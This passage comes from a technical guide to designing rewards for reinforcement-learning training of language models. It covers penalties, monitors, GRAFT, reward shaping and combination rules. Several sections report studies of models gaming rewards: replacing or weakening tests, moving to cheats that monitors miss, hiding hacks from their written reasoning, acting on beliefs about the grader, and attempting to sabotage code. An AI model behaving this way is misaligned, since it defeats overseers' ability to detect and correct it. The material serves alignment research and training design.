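| Qwen2.5, original | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned with composite reward | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

For Qwen, the composite reward greatly reduced hacking on both sets of questions without lowering accuracy. For Llama, it reduced hacking only on the familiar questions. On MMLU-Pro, Llama with the composite reward had the lowest accuracy and the highest hacking rate of the three Llama versions, although with 200 questions the differences could be due to chance. Fine-tuning had raised Llama's hacking rate on MedQA from 3 to 11 percent, and the composite reward removed only part of that increase.

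These hacking rates come from the same detectors as the penalties, so a policy that learned to avoid the stock phrases would score well whether or not its reasoning had improved. In a separate test of different thresholds, the overall violation rate was 13 percent without the composite reward and 2 percent with it, but almost all the violations were structural. The similarity detector flagged at most 1 percent of responses even without the penalty, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether P_answer works. People preferred the penalised Llama model's responses to the original model's, but this may reflect the fine-tuning rather than the penalties.

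### How a monitor's errors change what pays

Developers can use the same approach with a monitor, a program or LLM judge that reads each episode and flags forbidden behaviour. In the simplest version, the training code subtracts a penalty c from the reward of every flagged episode. Let d be the share of cheats that the monitor flags and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If a cheat always passes the checker and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, the average rewards are:

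- 1 − d·c for cheating
- p − f·c for honest work

Cheating has a higher average reward than honest work when the penalty c is below (1 − p) / (d − f). Suppose the monitor catches 80 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time. The break-even penalty is then 0.7 / 0.75, or about 0.93. A penalty of 1, which cancels the reward for passing, is just large enough, because cheating then averages 0.20 and honest work 0.25. On a harder task where honest attempts succeed only 5 percent of the time, cheating still averages 0.20 but honest work averages 0, so the same penalty is too small. The table gives the break-even penalty for weaker monitors with the same false-alarm rate.

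| Cheats detected | Honest success rate 30% | Honest success rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| 5% | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

The formula suggests that a designer can make up for a weak monitor with a heavy penalty. With GRPO, a heavy penalty has a cost, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks every other difference in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains one honest success, three honest failures, three cheats that the monitor catches and one that it misses. The advantages are:

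| Penalty | Honest success | Missed cheat | Honest failure | Caught cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.16 | −1.12 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −1.29 |

With a penalty of 1, a caught cheat counts the same as an honest failure. With a penalty of 2, it counts as worse, which is probably what the designer wants. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 shrinks the difference in advantage between an honest success and an honest failure from 2.31 to 0.22, so the policy learns little about solving the task. The missed cheat gets the same advantage as the honest success at every penalty.

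False alarms do the most harm when they are concentrated on one kind of honest work. Random false alarms mainly add noise, but a monitor that flags every change to a test file penalises an agent even when the user asked it to update an outdated test. If a success earns 1 and the penalty is 2, a flagged success gets −1, while an honest failure gets 0. Over many episodes, the policy learns to leave test files alone even when the task requires changing them.

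Missed cases usually follow a pattern too, which the average detection rate doesn't show. An 80 percent rate could mean that every cheat has an 80 percent chance of detection, as the formula assumes, or that the monitor always catches one form of cheating, which makes up 80 percent of cheats, and never catches another. In the latter case, the second form earns the full reward however large the penalty is. As training makes the first form rarer, the second makes up a growing share of cheats, and the detection rate falls towards zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

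This can happen only if the policy sometimes produces the undetected form. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a small simulated policy and found that traits correlated with reward became more common, while a trait absent from all the available responses could not become more or less common. A designer can therefore sample many responses before training and look for cheats that the monitor misses.

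### Cheating in the forms a monitor misses

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested a monitor of this second kind. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine a list of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and earns the full reward if the solution passes that test.

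A model can exploit this by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor caught every case where the model replaced the test, but none of the other two exploits. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7 percent of attempts. This rate reflects an initial round of supervised training meant to make it cheat more consistently.

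Without a penalty, the policy learned to replace the test on most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the check on about 26 percent of attempts. The monitor never detected these deletions, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no cheating. The outcome was similar at every penalty size that Ward and colleagues tried, as the arithmetic predicts when the detection rate is zero.

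They found the same pattern in six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model answered questions about everyday objects, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer plus a flawed bonus of 0.1 for each of four emphatic words. The monitor flagged three of the words but not "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, the model consistently used "indeed". Across the six tasks, penalising flagged responses and dropping them from the update both left a model that cheated almost exclusively in ways the monitor didn't detect.

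Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors that would make penalties fail in this way, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. Their monitors were also simple rules. An LLM judge would probably recognise more forms of cheating, but its errors could follow patterns that are harder for the designer to predict.

### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

Models often mention shortcuts openly in their written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalising this reasoning along with the action can make it a less reliable guide to misbehaviour.

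Google has since published figures from a run in which this happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for shortcuts that also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

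| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Solution features associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks rose in line with the solution features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked hacking by counting the related terms would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

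Google also looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

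A designer can follow the same rule by computing penalties only from actions and final results. If an LLM judge receives the whole transcript, the reasoning can affect its score even when the prompt covers only the result. The medical composite reward breaks the rule by design, because P_answer scores only the reasoning section.

### Attention to the grader

Penalties are supposed to make a policy avoid a behaviour because it is wrong for the task, but a policy could also learn to avoid whatever it believes the grader will penalise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure it.

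In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such cases suggest that models act on their beliefs about the grader, but models may distrust claims in a prompt, and they can act on a belief without writing it down. The researchers therefore used training to change these beliefs.

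They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact Python construction called a list comprehension, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is:

grader gap = comprehension rate of the first copy − comprehension rate of the second copy

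If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Because the grader and the developer always disagree, the gap can't come from a general tendency to do whatever is favoured in the documents.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The grader gap generally grew over the run on three neutral features of coding style, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. The method also passed a check on a model based on gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such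 model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which was consistent with its trainers' view that it had learned the hacking less fully.

The researchers then instilled in each checkpoint either the belief that graders reward honesty or the belief that they reward finishing the task at any cost. In one test, an agent promised its supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on the instilled belief, while the early checkpoint's changed little. A late checkpoint that behaved well might therefore do so only because it expected graders to reward honesty.

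This matters for penalties because a reward-seeking policy and a well-behaved one can act identically when graded. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against misbehaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about the grader. They did not test whether penalties themselves increase reward-seeking. Their o3 evidence comes from a single run, so it doesn't show that every capability run increases reward-seeking.

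### Keeping what is learned from cheats removable

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), an alternative in which the monitor never affects the reward. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer. The first set, the retain adapter, is meant to hold what the model learns about the task, and the second, the forget adapter, what it learns about cheating.

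During training, the policy generates responses with both adapters switched on. If the monitor flags a response, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, it changes both adapters. Flagged and unflagged cheats receive the same reward, so switching to forms the monitor misses doesn't increase the policy's reward. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

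The finished model must work with the retain adapter alone, so GRAFT also trains it that way on separate tasks that offer no chance to cheat. In the arithmetic experiment, these tasks were ordinary programming problems.

With both adapters on, the policy trained with GRAFT replaced the test on up to 38 percent of attempts. With the forget adapter removed, it cheated in any form on 1.6 percent, below its starting rate. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible was also roughly 16 percentage points higher than before training. A control policy trained with both adapters but without separating the updates still cheated on about 22 percent of attempts after one adapter was removed.

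It isn't obvious why removing what the model learned from detected cheats should also prevent undetected ones, which still update both adapters. In the arithmetic task, the policy already earned full reward by replacing the test, so it had little to gain from other cheats, which never became common. A penalty instead removes the easy cheat and leaves the others as the best ones available. This explanation doesn't fit some of the smaller tasks, where the policy kept producing undetected cheats throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may absorb much of what the model learns from those cheats, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

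GRAFT can fail in several ways:

- What the forget adapter learns from detected cheats may not carry over to the rest. In one small task, swapping the forms that the monitor could and couldn't detect left a policy that cheated about 60 percent of the time.
- If the policy comes to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest successes to learn from. In a sorting task with this problem, a penalty did slightly better on the intended task.
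- Unflagged responses update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can remove useful skills as well. GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the intended task.
- Tasks that offer no chance to cheat may be hard to find. Without the separate training, performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six small tasks, although it made no significant difference in the arithmetic one.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the same work, that the experiments used small models and simple monitors. The largest test trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding episodes instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the episodes contained cheating, and the monitor had labelled a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the trained model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about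 30 percent for the original model. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear lead over most other methods.

GRAFT still needs some labelled cheats. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a variant without labels, which initialises one adapter with a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with hacking. This variant suppressed about 63 percent of hacking, less than methods that use labelled examples.

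### Limiting the harm when a policy does cheat

Penalties and GRAFT are both meant to keep cheating out of the finished model. Anthropic has also studied what else a model learns when these methods fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of reward hacks and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

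Three remedies worked against the wider misbehaviour. The first was preventing the hacking itself, which is the best argument for an effective penalty. A penalty that only moves the cheating into undetected forms may not give the same protection. The second was safety training on a wider range of situations. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer spread into other kinds of misbehaviour.

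Inoculation prompting therefore limits the damage but does not fix task performance. Ward and colleagues tested it as a way to reduce the hacking itself, removing the prompt after training. In the arithmetic task, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, it worked as well as GRAFT. It needs no monitor during training, but writing a good prompt requires knowing which hacks to expect.

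A penalty is still reasonable when a program can detect the shortcut exactly and the policy has no similar shortcut to switch to. An unauthorised change to a protected file is a good thing to penalise if the designer can't make the file read-only. For a monitor with known gaps, Ward and colleagues suggest weighing the risk of undetected cheating against the better task performance that penalties often allow. A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others to decide which adapter to update.

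## Combining the terms into one reward

A training algorithm needs a single reward for each response or step, so a designer with a format term, a list of milestones and a penalty for editing tests must choose a rule for combining them. The rule determines whether a well-presented response that fails the task can score higher than a less polished one that succeeds. With GRPO, it also affects whether each term's weight has the effect the designer intended.

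### Four combination rules

A weighted sum adds every auxiliary term to the outcome reward, whatever the outcome. A gate adds auxiliary credit only if the outcome is right. An override checks a list of cases in order and uses the first that applies, so a right answer might get exactly 1 while only wrong answers get partial credit. A constraint sets a required level for an auxiliary measure, and training maximizes the outcome reward while meeting that level.

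The table gives the total reward under three of the rules when a single auxiliary term is worth at most 0.2.

| Response | Weighted sum | Gate | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, full auxiliary credit | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Right, no auxiliary credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, full auxiliary credit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, no auxiliary credit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gate suits a quality that matters only in a correct result, such as brevity, but it can't help a policy that always fails. An override can rank failures while giving every success the same reward. This suits milestones, because a policy that succeeds by an unlisted route isn't penalized. Overrides can also lower a reward. For example, a run in which the agent edited a protected file might get 0 even if its code passes.

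For a constraint, the training code usually adjusts a weight as it goes. Suppose a designer wants at least 95 percent of responses to be in the user's language. After each update, the code changes the weight w:

w ← max(0, w + η(0.95 − share))

η sets how fast the weight adjusts. If 80 percent of responses meet the constraint and η is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.075. It falls again once the share exceeds 95 percent. The designer chooses an acceptable level, which is often easier to justify than an exchange rate. The constraint doesn't control which 5 percent of responses fail, and if the policy can't reach the level, the weight keeps growing until the constraint term outweighs the outcome reward.

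### How large the weights can be

Suppose the outcome reward is 1 or 0, each auxiliary term lies between 0 and 1, and no weight is negative. The lowest-scoring right answer has no auxiliary credit and gets 1. The highest-scoring wrong answer has full credit on every term and gets Σ wᵢ. Every right answer therefore scores higher than every wrong one exactly when

Σ wᵢ < 1

More generally, if a right outcome is worth Δ more than a wrong one and term i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ, the condition is

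Σ |wᵢ| (bᵢ − aᵢ) < Δ

Penalties count towards this total because a right answer can incur them. Two bonuses of 0.2 and a penalty of up to 0.5 total 0.9, which is safe. A third bonus of 0.2 brings the total to 1.1, and a wrong answer with all three bonuses then gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a right answer with the full penalty and no bonuses.

Each term's range must cover the whole episode, because a bonus of 0.02 for each valid tool call adds up to 1.2 over 60 calls unless the designer caps it.

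Some penalties should deliberately violate the bound. If tampering with the tests must always score lower than an honest failure, the penalty has to exceed the reward for passing. The designer can express this more clearly with an override than with a large weight, and can then apply the bound to the remaining terms.

The bound also applies to individual responses, whereas training compares methods by their average reward. Suppose one method solves 30 percent of problems and never earns the bonus of 0.2, while another always produces the rewarded format but solves only 25 percent. With a weighted sum, the first averages 0.30 and the second 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so training favours the less accurate method even though no wrong answer scores higher than a right one. With a gate, the second method averages 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, so the two tie. A weighted sum favours the second method whenever the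 bonus is larger than the difference in accuracy, so it is better to choose the weight by how much accuracy one is willing to lose than by the bound.

### Why a small weight may give no protection

With GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels a term's weight when every attempt fails. If all four answers to a problem are wrong and one earns a bonus of 0.05, that answer's advantage is about 1.73, the same as for a lone correct answer. The weight cancels in any group whose outcomes all earn the same reward c. Response i gets c + w·aᵢ, where aᵢ is its auxiliary score, and its advantage is:

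Aᵢ = (w·aᵢ − w·ā) / (w·s) = (aᵢ − ā) / s

Here ā and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's auxiliary scores. Reducing the weight during training has no effect in such groups until the weight reaches zero.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for a method that has no reference answer and instead rewards agreement with the majority answer. The method's auxiliary term is too small to rank a disagreeing response above an agreeing one. But when all responses agree, the term alone determines the advantages, which are still full-sized. If they all agree on a wrong answer, the term trains the policy to prefer one version of the mistake over another.

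A gate removes the problem when every answer is wrong but not when every answer is right. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of eight correct answers, seven with the same auxiliary score and one with a slightly lower score. Normalising with the sample standard deviation gives the lower-scoring answer a normalised score of −2.47, however small the difference. In another group, four answers are right with full auxiliary credit and four are wrong. If the code normalises correctness and the auxiliary term separately and adds them with equal weights, each wrong answer gets a total of about −1.87. The update therefore discourages a right answer with a trivial flaw more strongly than a wrong answer.

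Finely graded scores make such tiny differences common. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to recommend items and considers rewarding each item by the share of respondents who named it. If one list in a group contains an item that one respondent in 40 named, and the other lists contain no named items, that item produces the same advantage as one that all 40 named. In one run with this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model drifted so far from its reference copy that training diverged after about 850 steps. This is a worst case, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally once the developers also controlled length.

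The table compares remedies using the group of four wrong answers and a group with one right answer and no bonuses.

| Method | One bonus of 0.05, all wrong | One right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Add 0.1 to the standard deviation first | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| Don't divide | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Normalise each term separately, then apply the weights | 0.09 | 1.73 |
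| Drop groups whose outcomes are all the same | 0 | 1.73 |
| Gate the bonus on a right answer | 0 | 1.73 |

The small constant that training code often adds to the standard deviation gives almost no protection. A constant of 0.0001 leaves the first advantage at 1.72, so the designer must choose a constant about as large as the differences that matter.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation has mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that this division magnifies noise when scores are noisy and close together. Removing it improved quality and diversity in training with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, exact rewards. *GDPO* (2026), however, reports a failure without the division when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools. The figures are percentages on a tool-calling benchmark,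 averaged over five runs for each trained version.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO, with separate normalisation | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Separate normalisation did best here, and the weights still have their intended effect when one term is constant across the group. It still magnifies small differences within each term, as the *CONCUR* example shows, so an unreliable term needs a small weight. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, this kept the graded reward improving, although dividing by each group's standard deviation helped more on the 2-billion-parameter model.

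Dropping groups with identical outcomes gives the strongest protection, but it also discards every group in which all attempts fail. If the designer added the term to rank those failures, the term should stay in the update for those groups, with its weight applied after normalisation.

### The bicycle and potential-based shaping

Rewarding progress towards a goal can fail, even when progress is what the designer wants, if moving away from the goal is not penalised. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and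 losing nothing on the rest.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent on a short line of positions. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time. With no time limit, the agent can collect more than 100 without reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because going back and forth then loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

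Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general method. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much a reward one step later counts. Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards are

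(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}))

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the last. The sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't choose its starting state, so it can't change this amount, and the policy with the highest reward is the same with or without shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (A positive rescaling of the original reward is harmless too.)

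Klassen adds that the shift by −Φ(s₀) applies to every policy. A nearly optimal policy therefore stays exactly as close to the optimum as before. Ideally, the potential of each state would equal the expected future reward under the best policy, because the value of every good step would then show up immediately in the reward. A designer rarely knows that number but can approximate it. In a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, one potential used the number of flags collected and an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal.

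### Why the potential cancels in GRPO

In language-model training, γ is often 1. If the final potential is also zero, the shaping rewards for each response sum to −Φ(s₀). All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so this sum is the same for all of them. GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean, which leaves every whole-response advantage unchanged.

Suppose a coding agent's potential is the share of visible tests that pass. In both runs below, the share starts at 0.2. In the failed run, it rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3. In the successful run, it rises to 0.3 and then to 0.9. The potential drops to zero when the agent finishes.

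| Run | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Finishing | Total shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Successful | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

The shaping matters only if training credits each step separately. If an action's credit is the sum of the rewards that follow it, including the final outcome, an action taken in state s gets the outcome reward minus Φ(s). The potential Φ(s) acts as a running estimate of how well the episode is going. In the failed run, the two edits get −0.2 and −0.6, so the edit that broke working tests gets most of the penalty. In the successful run, they get 0.8 and 0.7.

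Two coding mistakes undo the guarantee. The first is leaving the final potential at the share of tests passing, which makes the total Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). That is an ordinary bonus, with a weight of 1, for passing visible tests, and a policy can exploit it like any other. The second is using a discount in F but adding the rewards without discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5 at 100 intermediate states, this subtracts an extra 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5, which penalises long episodes.

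Some algorithms learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward of taking each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for these algorithms, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as starting with Q-values based on the potential. Potential-based shaping is therefore close to Sutton and Barto's advice on where to put knowledge about how to do a task. GRPO doesn't learn Q-values, which is another way to see why whole-response training gains nothing from potential-based shaping.

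### When a process reward preserves the best actions

Most step scores don't have the potential-based form, but some still favour the right actions. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives an exact condition. For each history h, meaning the transcript so far, let A*_out(h) be the actions that allow the highest expected outcome reward, and A*_process(h) those that allow the highest total process reward. In both cases, the policy acts as well as possible afterwards. Every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome reward if and only if

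A*_process(h) ⊆ A*_out(h) at every history h

The two rewards can differ in every value as long as this inclusion holds. A tie can break the inclusion, because a policy may choose the worse of two actions with equal process reward.

Wu and colleagues also give a condition that is sufficient, but not necessary, for the process values to rank the best action first. Each action's process value must differ from its expected outcome reward by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. If the best action leads to success 70 percent of the time and the next best 60 percent, the process values must be off by less than 0.05 to meet this condition, which is demanding for a learned scorer.

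The researchers tested the condition on tasks where an agent buys information from tools and then guesses a hidden answer, so that a program can compute the best strategy exactly. Training on outcomes produced behaviour close to the best strategy, while training on a score for immediate progress led to behaviour close to a strategy that looks only one step ahead. The researchers then varied the weight of later progress in the current action's score from 0 to 1. On test cases that separate the two strategies, the trained policies switched to the better one at weights between 0.5 and 0.7, and the last violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95.

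A 1.5-billion-parameter language model showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when it read the tasks in ordinary language. These tasks are small and their scorers are hand-written, but in practice milestones and step scores should reflect what a step makes possible later, because a score that looks accurate one step at a time can still favour the wrong plan.

### Learning a step reward from successes and failures

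Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, construct a step reward that keeps the outcome-optimal policy without a hand-written potential. They compare how often each step occurs in past successes and failures:

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip_β( log [ w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a) ] )

Here w⁺ is the share of successful episodes in which the agent took action a in state s at that point in the episode, and w⁻ is the same share for failures. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets its weight. If a step occurs in 60 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69, so with λ = 0.1 and β = 1 the step earns about 0.07.

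Any policy that maximises this reward provably also maximises the outcome reward, for any positive λ and β. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic results, that states and actions are countable, and that w⁺ and w⁻ come from simple counts. The reason is easiest to see in a failed episode. Every step after the last one that also occurs in a recorded success gets the minimum reward, −λβ. Because results are deterministic, the policy could have repeated the rest of that success instead. Those steps would have earned at least −λβ each, and the episode would have ended with an extra reward of 1.

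This argument fails when a poor action succeeds by luck. Suppose one action succeeds 10 percent of the time but succeeded on its only recorded attempt, while another succeeded on five of ten attempts. The first gets the maximum bonus because it has no recorded failures, and the second gets a slightly negative one. With λ and β both 1, the expected totals are 1.1 and about 0.32, so the worse action has the higher expected reward.

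The experiments are in robotics, where the method roughly halved the training needed to fine-tune one kind of robot-control model. Tsao and colleagues replaced the counts with a trained classifier because robots rarely revisit exactly the same state. Language models would need the same replacement because most long texts occur only once. With counts, a step that appears in only one run would get the maximum value if that run succeeded and the minimum if it failed. The theorem's main assumption is that steps are deterministic. Appending a token meets this assumption, but tool results can vary between runs, which violates it.

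### What preserving the optimum leaves out

These guarantees preserve the best policy for the outcome reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the checker accepts an edited test file, a successful cheat earns the same outcome reward as an honest solution. Potential-based shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to both totals, so no choice of potential can make the cheat score lower than the honest solution. In that case the designer wants to change the optimum, and fixing the checker or adding a penalty would change it.

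We can also infer little from the guarantees about a policy that has not reached the optimum, and training almost always stops before that point. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the original rewards. Shifting the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences the potential encodes. Two potentials that share an optimum can therefore produce quite different results after the same amount of training.

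A stronger guarantee would be that no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable and proves that this condition almost never holds if the policy can choose actions with any probabilities. In that case, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same average. The theorem applies to a fixed environment and to rewards that depend on states and actions. Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist when the set of available policies is finite.

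The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often the policy produces each behaviour, so small changes can trade one behaviour for another. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and any other wrong answer earns 0. This reward easily satisfies the weight bound. If the policy gives right answers 1 percentage point less often but wrong answers in the right format 20 points more often, its average reward rises by 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 even though its accuracy falls.

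Potential-based shaping avoids this because it preserves the ranking of all policies, whereas success visitation matching preserves only the top of the ranking. The theorem shows only that a harmful trade exists, not that training will find one, so the designer still has to track the outcome reward separately.

### A reward with overrides, worked through

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) combines milestones, overrides and penalties in a reward for a single competition problem. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation describes two lines, which contain 67 and 51 of these points. Both lines pass through the origin, so the answer is 117, and a solver who counts the origin twice gets 118.

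The reward follows these rules:

- An exact answer of 117 in a box gets 1.0.
- The known near miss, 118, gets 0.6.
- Any other response gets 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for five milestones, which an LLM judge checks.
- A response that repeats itself without reaching the exact answer loses 0.3.
- A response without a boxed answer loses 0.5.
- The total can't fall below 0.

| Response | Calculation | Reward |
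|---|---|---|
| 117 in a box | Exact answer | 1.0 |
| 118 in a box | Near miss | 0.6 |
| 118 in a box, with repetition | 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Another number in a box, first four milestones | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Another number in a box, first three milestones, with repetition | 0.20 − 0.3, raised to the floor | 0 |
| All five milestones, no box | 0.60 − 0.5 | 0.1 |

The exact answer earns at least 0.4 more than any alternative, so partial credit can't outscore it. Later milestones have higher weights because Clay and colleagues worried that with equal credit, a policy could learn to stop after the first few steps. The floor prevents large negative rewards, but it also gives the response with three milestones and some repetition the same reward as an empty one, so the update can't favour its useful steps.

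The near-miss rule checks only the number, so a bare guess of 118 gets 0.6, more than a derivation that reaches four milestones but contains an arithmetic slip. If every response in a group gave 118, all the GRPO advantages would be zero and the policy would get no training signal to correct the last step.

With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the problem rose from 3.9 to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when only the exact answer counted. Clay and colleagues also trained a version they had first taught to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the exact answer. They interpreted this increase as partial learning, but a reward of 0.6 could come from either the near miss or a complete set of milestones, so the average can't show how much the policy had learned. Because the experiment used one problem and a reward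 written for it, it shows that partial credit can lead a policy to an answer it rarely finds, but not that the model became better at mathematics.

In a simpler task, the reward had no override for exact success. The model had to produce a 68-character film quote, and its reward fell in proportion to the number of wrong characters, so one wrong character lowered it by about 1.5 percent. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model that rarely produced the quote at first, this graded reward raised the exact-match rate to 48.8 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for an exact-match reward. A version that had already learned the quote did better with the exact-match reward, probably because the graded reward scored a near miss almost as high as an exact match.

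### The case for bounded rewards

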